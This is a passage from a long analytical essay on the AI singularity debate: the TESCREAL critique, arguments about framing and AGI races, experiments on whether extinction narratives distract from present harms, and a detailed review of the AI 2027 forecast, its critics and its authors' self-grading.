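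Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as summarized by Jaiswal (2025), distinguishes two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made altering people within a single generation conceivable. Transhumanism connects the two, because some of its founders were eugenicists. Julian Huxley, for instance, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

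They also claim that discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement, citing its preoccupation with IQ and statements by its leading figures. Torres's main example in Truthdig is Nick Bostrom, who claimed in a 1990s email to the Extropians list that black people are less intelligent than white people. Bostrom later apologised, though Torres says he did not withdraw the claim.

The paper is more concrete about present harm. Companies that want a machine able to do anything build enormous models, which use a great deal of energy and learn from more data than anyone can document. Gebru and Torres say that calling AGI a safety problem lets these companies describe themselves as "AI safety" organisations while they sell unsafe products. Gebru's institute, DAIR, says in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they use this language "to evade accountability".

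Their best argument does not depend on history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but cannot properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. A hospital can check a program that reads mammograms against cases where doctors know the answer, but nobody can list every task that people might give a machine meant to do anything. A regulator could perhaps approve such a machine for one use at a time, but this would not cover uses that nobody had thought to test.

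Adam Becker, the astrophysicist whose talk Horgan drew on, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that the futures technology billionaires promise, with superintelligent machines, colonies on Mars and endless life, rest on poor science. He says their "ideology of technological salvation" reduces every problem to a technical one and suits people who make money from technology. He also raises physical objections, such as the toxic soil, scant air and dangerous radiation on Mars. But a reader could accept all he says about Mars and still expect machines to outthink people. His case against superintelligence relies on points that Kelly and Modis had also made, that intelligence is not a single quantity and that exponential growth comes to an end.

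### Is there a bundle?

In a 2023 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes called the idea a conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies with conflicting principles. Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, runs the institute.

Torres's definitions make this objection stronger. Early in the Truthdig article, a "TESCREAList" is someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies in the bundle. Later it is anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Any two people who fit the first definition must share at least one ideology, since each endorses at least four of the seven, but two people who are each linked to only two may share none. The second definition can therefore put a cosmist who wants to upload his mind in the same movement as a charity worker who reads LessWrong.

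Still, the label has some basis. The investor Marc Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, and the same people keep appearing under several of the headings. Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, asked Torres whether many people accept the whole bundle, and planned to poll veterans of transhumanism about it. A survey of people who work at AI companies would be more useful. It would show that the bundle exists if those who hold one of the seven beliefs are much more likely than their colleagues to hold the others.

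Critics also accuse Gebru and Torres of judging AGI by its intellectual ancestry. If they were arguing that AGI is a bad goal because eugenicists once held similar hopes, they would be committing the genetic fallacy. Galton also introduced correlation and regression, and nobody rejects those ideas because he was a eugenicist. Gebru and Torres can reply that they are describing attitudes that persist. Those attitudes are fair to investigate, since people who rank human beings by IQ may build machines that treat some groups badly. But a collection of offensive quotations doesn't show how common the attitudes are.

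Gebru and Torres have the most trouble explaining people who want AI slowed or stopped. Torres says that such "doomers" and the accelerationists who oppose them share a vision of advanced technology letting humanity flourish among the stars. That is true of some of them, including Yudkowsky, but the two groups want opposite policies. A company that warns of extinction while building AI may well be using the warning to look responsible. That doesn't explain why Yudkowsky's institute gives the same warning, since it wants such companies to stop.

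Fear of extinction also does not depend on longtermism. Torres writes that for longtermists the worst part of an AI catastrophe would be the trillions of future people who would never be born. But someone who cares only about the eight billion people alive now would still have reason to worry if they thought there was a 5 per cent chance that AI would kill them all, because that is an expected loss of 400 million lives.

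The history does support Gebru and Torres on one point: people who feared AGI helped fund the race to build it. Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded two organisations concerned with existential risk and was an early investor in DeepMind. Many of the funders who feared AGI have since regretted the race.

### How an "if" turns into a "then"

A frame is a way of presenting a subject that emphasizes some features over others. The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that frames can define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement on it and suggest a remedy. When a hospital buys software to read scans, for example, a newspaper might report that "AI is replacing radiologists". This describes a process with nobody in charge, and the obvious remedy is to retrain the radiologists. If the newspaper reports instead that the hospital's managers are replacing radiologists with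 software, readers can ask why, and whether patients do better. Both reports may be accurate, but the second gives readers someone to question, which is what Lanier had asked for in 2000.

Nordmann described a more subtle effect in *If and Then*, a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology, published a year before he wrote for IEEE Spectrum's special report. He noticed that writers begin by saying that if a technology becomes possible, it will have grave consequences. They then discuss those consequences as urgent, and by the end they treat the technology as a fact. In Nordmann's words, "the imagined future overwhelms the present".

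Suppose that machines have a 10 per cent chance of becoming able to improve themselves rapidly, and that if they do, there is an 80 per cent chance of mass unemployment. The chance of mass unemployment by this route is 8 per cent, but a writer who drops the "if" will discuss it as though it were 80 per cent. This can happen although nobody has said anything false, and the conditional statement may be well supported.

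Critics can also overlook that a claim is conditional. In the conference paper *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) attacks speculation about AGI, superintelligence and the singularity. One of his examples is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilisation. Bostrom wrote that if the hypothesis were true, preventing this might require everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones that officials can monitor. Grba presents this as Bostrom's solution rather than as a conditional claim, and compares it with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. His worry is still reasonable, since a government that liked the surveillance could easily ignore the condition.

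Grba makes a good case that the idea is vague. He points out that there is no agreed measure of intelligence, and that forecasters cannot check their methods against earlier singularities because there haven't been any. He also describes how large companies can gain an advantage by warning that AGI is too dangerous for most firms and asking for licences that keep their rivals out.

Elsewhere he comments on his opponents' psychology instead of answering their arguments. He writes that scientists' fondness for science fiction may be a sign of insensitivity to the real world, and that psychological maturity is in short supply among people who work in computing. He concludes that speculation about AI is "utterly frivolous". If the future is as hard to predict as he says, he has little basis for being so sure of that.

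Nordmann concluded that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to imaginary technologies have less for real ones. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists should attend to whatever matters most, which can include a speculative problem. An 8 per cent chance of mass unemployment would surely deserve some planning. Neither had measured whether thinking about one problem leaves people less concerned about another.

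### Belief in a race

Fisher and Severini, two political theorists at Georgetown University, think arguments about the future of AI are mostly arguments about history and technological change. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who believe AGI could soon transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
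| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | It is likely, but nobody can guarantee it (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Forecasts that far ahead are worthless or not worth making (the philosopher Margaret Boden) | Such forecasts are possible, but believers use the wrong curves (Modis) |

They also place two company leaders among the strong transformationalists. Sam Altman wrote in 2021 of an "unstoppable" future, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, describes exponential growth as part of the nature of technology. Suleyman distances himself from the word "singularity", but Fisher and Severini think he has kept the idea and replaced Kurzweil's purpose of the universe with "technology".

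Three questions divide the camps, and the authors say that no answer to them is open to scientific proof:

1. Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it were?
2. How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
3. Will progress speed up, stay steady or stall?

They explain the third question as a contest between innovations and bottlenecks, much like the dispute between Thorstad and his readers over diminishing returns. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so society must double its research effort in that time to keep progress steady. Later measurements could change the answer, which makes the third question much more open to evidence than the first.

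Fisher and Severini also require believers to prove too much. They say that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must show that technology will keep growing exponentially. But a person could expect steady or even slowing progress and still think that AI will reach human level before progress stops.

Their account of Bostrom shows how experts can repeat an assumption that is then mistaken for data. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied instead on surveys of experts, which put human-level AI around the middle of the century. In the larger of these surveys, fewer than a third of those invited replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Singularitarian ideas were common at the time among people interested in AGI. If many respondents had got their dates from Kurzweil or Vinge, the survey did not independently support those dates.

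The paper's most important claim is that believing AGI is inevitable helps bring it about. Fisher and Severini start from Vinge's point about competition and add that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

A small example shows how this could happen. Two companies are deciding whether to spend $4 billion on a race to AGI. If AGI is achievable, the winner gains $10 billion and the other company loses $10 billion. If both race, they are equally likely to win. Let q be the probability the companies assign to AGI being achievable.

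If the rival races, a company that also races expects to lose its $4 billion, because the possible gain and loss cancel out. A company that holds back expects to lose $10q billion. If the rival holds back, racing is worth $(10q − 4) billion and holding back is worth nothing. In both cases, racing is the better choice when q is above 40 per cent. Companies that put q at 30 per cent will hold back. If a persuasive book raises their estimate to 50 per cent, both will race and each will expect to lose $4 billion, even though the technology has not changed.

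But the companies in this example start racing at 50 per cent, well short of certainty, so critics who persuade people that AGI is probable rather than inevitable will leave most of the pressure in place. Governments could relieve that pressure without changing anyone's forecast by enforcing an agreement that neither company races. Belief also cannot produce AGI if AGI is impossible, and two companies that believe in it would then waste their money.

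### What alarming headlines do to other worries

The distraction charge became prominent after ChatGPT appeared. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) renews the charge and adds that nobody has seen recursive self-improvement or any other precondition of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good's paper, so people should lower their estimate of the risk.

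That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because Good's intelligence explosion would begin only once machines were better than people at designing machines. Sixty years without an explosion before that point are about as likely if he was right as if he was wrong, so they are little evidence either way. By 2026, AI companies were also reporting that their systems did a growing share of AI development.

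Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction charge directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Each person was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, each group on a different topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. To keep the writing style the same across topics, the researchers used real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times.

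Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In the third study, even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points, when it should have fallen if the distraction charge were right. A smaller rise in the third study could have been due to chance.

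One result went the other way. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and about three or four would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The third, larger study found a rise of 0.11 points, well within the range of chance. Its published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

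The experiments have two other limits. Participants read only five headlines, and people may react differently to a subject they hear about every day for years. The main measures also let participants express as much concern as they liked about every risk. Someone can rate both biased software and human extinction nine out of ten, but a legislator with limited time has to choose between them. Hoes's own description of the findings was more cautious than the paper's title. In a University of Zurich announcement, she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

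Extinction may not be a compelling subject for most people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They found that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigns about extinction are unlikely to be the reason the public neglects nearer harms. Some of the researchers work for organisations that try to mobilise people about AI, so they have a practical interest in finding out which messages work, but perhaps also in showing that a new approach is needed.

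### Grants and laws

Critics who say the idea of a singularity distracts from present harms are mostly concerned with its effect on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested. It says that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple effect on individuals but does not settle whether the idea affects funding, expertise and regulation.

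Work on AI risk has received large sums. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, received more than $600 million. It argues that so much concern needs a correspondingly strong argument.

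Nobody can tell from these figures where the money would otherwise have gone. Research on biased hiring software lost funding only if Open Philanthropy would have spent some of the $336 million on it. It might instead have spent the money on malaria prevention or animal welfare, which it also funded. The totals are also small compared with the money spent on building the technology. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023 alone, so even if Open Philanthropy had spent the whole $336 million that year, that sum would have been little more than 1 per cent of what investors spent.

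Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction charge into steps. In their reconstruction, critics claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

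Defenders of the idea find most of the claimed links unsupported. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment in AI, and that executives dominated tobacco and energy policy without invoking a singularity. Their best evidence is that governments have still acted on present harms. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models but signed several on present problems such as deepfakes. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

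Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check the examples carefully. They show that legislators can deal with present harms while others worry about extinction, but not how much more the legislators would have done otherwise. Such measures can also be short-lived, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there could be some trade-offs. For example, a developer might put its effort into removing biased material from training data, which would do little against a machine that escapes control.

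The definition of AI safety can also divert attention from present harms without changing anyone's opinions. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares two imaginary worlds. In one, institutions rank research by how much it would reduce any harm from AI, and in the other they count only catastrophic harms from future systems. In the second world, institutions rank a project on biased hiring software last and leave its experts out of meetings, even if everyone agrees that the bias is bad.

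Something like this distraction from present harms has happened in Britain. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who study bias lost a possible source of government support. But the announcement stressed crime and national security, so belief in a singularity may have had little to do with the change.

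### Two other ways to describe AI

Some critics have tried to replace the singularity with another way of looking at AI. The best known are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still be important. They compare AI with electricity, which transformed industry only after factory owners had spent decades redesigning their buildings and work around it.

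Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and the slower process of getting people and organisations to adopt them. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. They therefore expect the largest effects to take decades. They also expect people to stay in control, with more of their work becoming directing and checking AI. They want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, could concentrate power and make things worse.

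Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that July in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that slow adoption in hospitals need not delay AI development, because AI companies can use AI in their own research immediately. They also thought that people were already adopting AI much faster than they had adopted earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a doctor asking a chatbot a question does not change how a hospital works. That is a good answer about the economy but a weaker one about AI companies, which rarely have patients to protect and have strong reasons to adopt their own tools early.

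Calling AI "normal" also frames the debate, and can end an argument as prematurely as calling it "inevitable" does. Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that they are making a prediction and a recommendation as well as describing the present. A reader who remembers only the title may miss the prediction, which could turn out to be wrong.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, also from 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal rather than to the forecast that it will arrive. They describe six traps, including the illusion of consensus, in which researchers all say they are working towards AGI but may mean quite different things. Another is "generality debt", in which engineers put off deciding what a system is for because they assume a general enough system will cope, and somebody has to make those decisions later. They want researchers to name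 specific goals, pursue several at once, and let more kinds of people help choose them.

Their proposal would make claims of progress easier to check, because a test can disprove the claim that a system "finds 90 per cent of these tumours" but not the claim that it "brings us closer to AGI". The main difficulty is that generality has turned out to be useful. Researchers used to build separate programs to translate, summarise and write code, and one large model now does all three, often better than the specialised programs did. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could rightly reply that generality may be a good means without being the goal, but a company that sells a general model has little reason to make that distinction.

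Defenders of the goal can also try to make it less vague. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Such a scale would address the illusion of consensus, because two researchers could check whether they meant the same level. But a hospital could not use it to decide whether it needs a machine at any of those levels.

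## AI 2027 and forecasts that can be checked

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its five writers included many dates and numbers so that readers could later judge who had been right. Their behavior since then is a good test of the charge of dogmatism.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work on AI 2027. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario in which he anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports. He worked with Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Thomas Larsen, who once did research at MIRI, and Romeo Dean, who was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander, who introduced the team in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, volunteered to make their text readable.

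### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that trains its AI systems to do AI research. Four milestones lead to superintelligence.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding that the company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the thinking that AI research requires, to the same standard | August 2027 |
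| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | December 2027 |

In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coder, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because experiments still need scarce computing power and extra coding brings diminishing returns. By September a better system is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. AI 2027 includes the bottlenecks that Thorstad stressed, but forecasts that they will slow the explosion without stopping it.

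AI 2027 dates each step by estimating how long it would take human researchers alone and how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people five years takes six months if AI makes the work ten times faster. Neither number has been measured, because the machines do not exist yet, and AI 2027 says that events during 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than in its story.

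They also gave later dates than the title suggests. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. The most likely year can come well before the median if many later years each have a modest chance.

### METR's time horizon

The forecast relies heavily on a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI system, and works out how the system's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The system's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes 80 per cent of the time. A system with a one-hour horizon may itself finish such a task in minutes.

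According to the scenario's summary of METR's findings, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. The forecasters started from an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon must become 8,000 times as long, which takes about thirteen doublings.

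Thirteen doublings would end in late 2032 if each took seven months (91 months in all), or in early 2030 if each took four and a half. If the first took four and a half months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before, all thirteen would take about 34 months and end in early 2028. The forecasters gave this accelerating pattern, which they called superexponential, a weight of about 45 per cent. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which made the dates earlier still.

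The measure is limited to software, and the people METR timed were often new to the tasks, so experts who know a codebase would finish sooner. The long-term trend combines three sets of tasks with different properties. METR has to time more human work to measure longer horizons, and in May 2026 it said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model. One of its main targets was the accelerating curve. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

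Even with an absurd starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter than the 15 minutes used in the calculation above, the same calculation has the machine reaching year-long tasks only about eleven months later.

Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past poorly. For earlier years, it implied that AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI. Finally, titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's data, given plausible reasons for ignoring some points. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives anywhere from less than a year away to never.

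In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues traced the backwards result to a programming error. The model assumed that AI made algorithmic research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. The code set the halfway value at about 3.1, but Lifland had meant it to be about 1.9. Correcting it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

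Corrections prompted by the critics titotal and Peter Johnson moved the median date for a superhuman coder, under Lifland's assumptions, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent. The team paid each critic $500. Few authors pay people to find their mistakes, but these mistakes were large, and a million people could have read the forecast before anyone corrected it.

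The authors stood by the accelerating curve. They said that a much weaker machine should also start with a longer doubling time, which refutes the nanosecond example. They also argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so if one ever exists, growth must at some point outpace steady doubling. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. They admitted that growth could stay close to steady doubling until near the end. They still said that they should have given the accelerating curve more weight than 45 per cent, though their newer model gave later dates overall.

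Titotal thought that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support. The AI 2027 team replied that people cannot avoid relying on some forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is implicitly betting that AI will not soon make the degree worthless. They wrote that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". That is true for readers who know how far to discount the model, but a precise date can make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

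### When the story outruns the evidence

Many people read the story, but far fewer read the model behind it. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true. A scenario with twenty steps, each 90 per cent likely if the earlier ones have happened, has about a 12 per cent chance of happening in full. Readers seldom allow for this. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts.

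Lifland acknowledged the trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out even when a particular one is unlikely. The authors compare their scenario to a war game about Taiwan, which can prepare officers for a war that unfolds differently. However, officers know that a war game is an exercise, while readers may take a scenario with a year as its title for a prediction.

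After confusion over the scenario, its authors added a note in November 2025 saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive. According to Longterm Wiki, they corrected press reports in a January 2026 post and said they had never been confident that it would arrive in 2027.

Someone who worked on the scenario defended it in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, saying that its makers had tried to make it compelling only if its claims were true. The supporting research may meet that standard, because a critic can find errors in it and weaken the case. The story itself does not, because it remained just as gripping after the corrections cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 almost in half.

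That comment appeared under a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also criticises titotal's presentation. He welcomes the substance of the critique but thinks it goes too far in places, and he objects to the word "bad" in its title. Titotal also wrote a rival scenario, "Slopworld", but said it was not a forecast. The scenario therefore can't be proved wrong, and it gives readers nothing to compare with *AI 2027* when the dates arrive.

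### The authors grade themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared their story with events up to the end of 2025. They concluded that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

AI 2027's least accurate forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software faults. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5. Its financial forecasts were more accurate. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

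Some of the successful predictions deserve little credit. The authors called their account of how companies train AI systems "an easy one" because it was already true when they published it. They reported that the leading American companies were at most two months apart, whereas AI 2027 had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. If each of the fifteen predictions counts equally, the mean is 75 per cent and the median 84. Because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, the authors averaged by category instead and got between 58 and 66 per cent. They chose the method that gave them the lower score, whereas Kurzweil's critics accused him of favouring himself when he graded his own predictions at 86 per cent.

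The time horizon was harder to grade. METR's measurements were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures, though a defender of the forecast could have quoted only the first and a critic only the second.

They then used the grade to adjust their dates. In the story, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence begins 21 months after publication, in early 2027. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

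### Dates that moved both ways

The forecasters' expected dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again in spring 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a new milestone, the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

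They cited METR's revised measurements, new models that had kept to the faster trend, and very strong sales of coding agents. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one year, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Tripling the horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, this judgement alone brought his date forward by about six months.

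In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and it moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. It also reported that some predictions had failed. The public considered AI much less important than the scenario predicted, and the Chinese government had apparently not merged its AI companies' research, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026.

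The same update introduced a simpler forecast based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and took the automated coder to correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the amount above 1 from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date is spring 2028.

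He took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, based on a METR study whose results METR thought were too low. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 delays the automated coder by almost two years, to spring 2030. When a reader asked about an earlier grading, the AI Futures Project said it had overestimated uplift in early 2025 and wished it had better estimates.

Kokotajlo was encouraged that forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate teams had found it, because the same few people chose the input values for all three forecasts. In a footnote, they said they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but might still have steered towards their existing views.

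### How outside forecasters and sceptics did

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey, run by AI Digest, that also asked people to predict benchmark scores and other measures for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, when the actual figure was 81. The respondents also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Because they overestimated one measure and underestimated the other, hype or denial alone doesn't explain their mistakes.

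The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting events in general. It reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Yet in its spring survey that year, the median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That explains only part of the gap with Kokotajlo, whose median forecast put superintelligence about a year after automated coding.

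Experts who underestimated AI's benchmark scores could still be right about those later dates, because a system can pass tests without being much use at work. In a randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers took longer over their tasks with early-2025 AI tools than without them. But experts who keep being surprised by test results have a reason to bring their dates forward, or to explain why the results don't matter.

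Sceptics have made fewer forecasts that can be checked, since many of them never give a date. The economist Bryan Caplan gave one in January 2023. After ChatGPT earned a D on his midterm exam, he bet that no AI would get A's on five of six such exams by early 2029. GPT-4 earned an A on the same midterm within about three months. The psychologist Gary Marcus correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, but he deserves only a little credit because Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not expect it that year either.

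A more useful comparison is with the steady trend that cautious readers of METR's data preferred in 2025. Anyone who assumed that horizons would keep doubling every seven months has so far underestimated their growth. Titotal had suggested that the recent acceleration was either a temporary blip or the start of a faster but steady trend. The second suggestion has held up reasonably well, and it does not require the accelerating curve.

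### Room to save the belief

Critics of the singularity have long asked believers for dates, probabilities and an honest count of failures. Kokotajlo and Lifland supplied all three, paid for corrections, and moved their dates both earlier and later for stated reasons. The simplest charge of dogmatism, that no evidence could change their minds about when AI will transform the world, therefore fails against them.

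A weaker version of the criticism still holds, because the authors express their results as a pace, which turns every shortfall into a delay. They interpret a score of 65 per cent as the scenario coming true more slowly, and they would interpret 20 per cent the same way. Their method includes checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they have not said what would count as veering off. When Hofstadter gave up his belief that human-level AI was centuries away, he changed his view of where things were heading as well as how fast.

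The authors also decide which predictions to count. For the August grade, they dropped the old benchmark predictions from mid-2025, which included their worst miss. A forecaster has some reason to ignore old results when estimating how fast AI is moving now, but a reader needs them to judge how well the authors forecast. The authors disclosed the change, so readers can add the dropped predictions back.

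The milestone being forecast has also changed, from the superhuman coder in 2025 to the automated coder, a somewhat lower bar, so dates for the two are not directly comparable. Since August 2026 the forecasts have also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows the companies down and 2028 passes without an automated coder, the forecasters can say that their condition did not hold. Chalmers's qualifier "absent defeaters" allows the same defence. The condition is reasonable for anyone studying the effects of a slowdown, but the forecasters would need to say beforehand how much slowing would void the forecast.

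Outside graders would remove some of this freedom, as Armstrong's volunteers did for Kurzweil. They could start with the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026, when its leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anyone can check those figures if the company publishes its accounts. In the model's typical run, the 80 per cent time horizon also reaches about three working weeks by then, or roughly 120 hours. METR could reliably measure only up to 16 hours in May, so graders may be unable to check the prediction closest to AI 2027's main claim.

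## The 2026 claims that the singularity has begun

*AI 2027* gave dates that readers could check. Around the same time, several leaders of AI companies stopped predicting the singularity and announced that it had started. Readers can check this claim only if they know what the speaker means by "singularity", and the speakers did not all mean the same thing.

### From a blog post to the IMF

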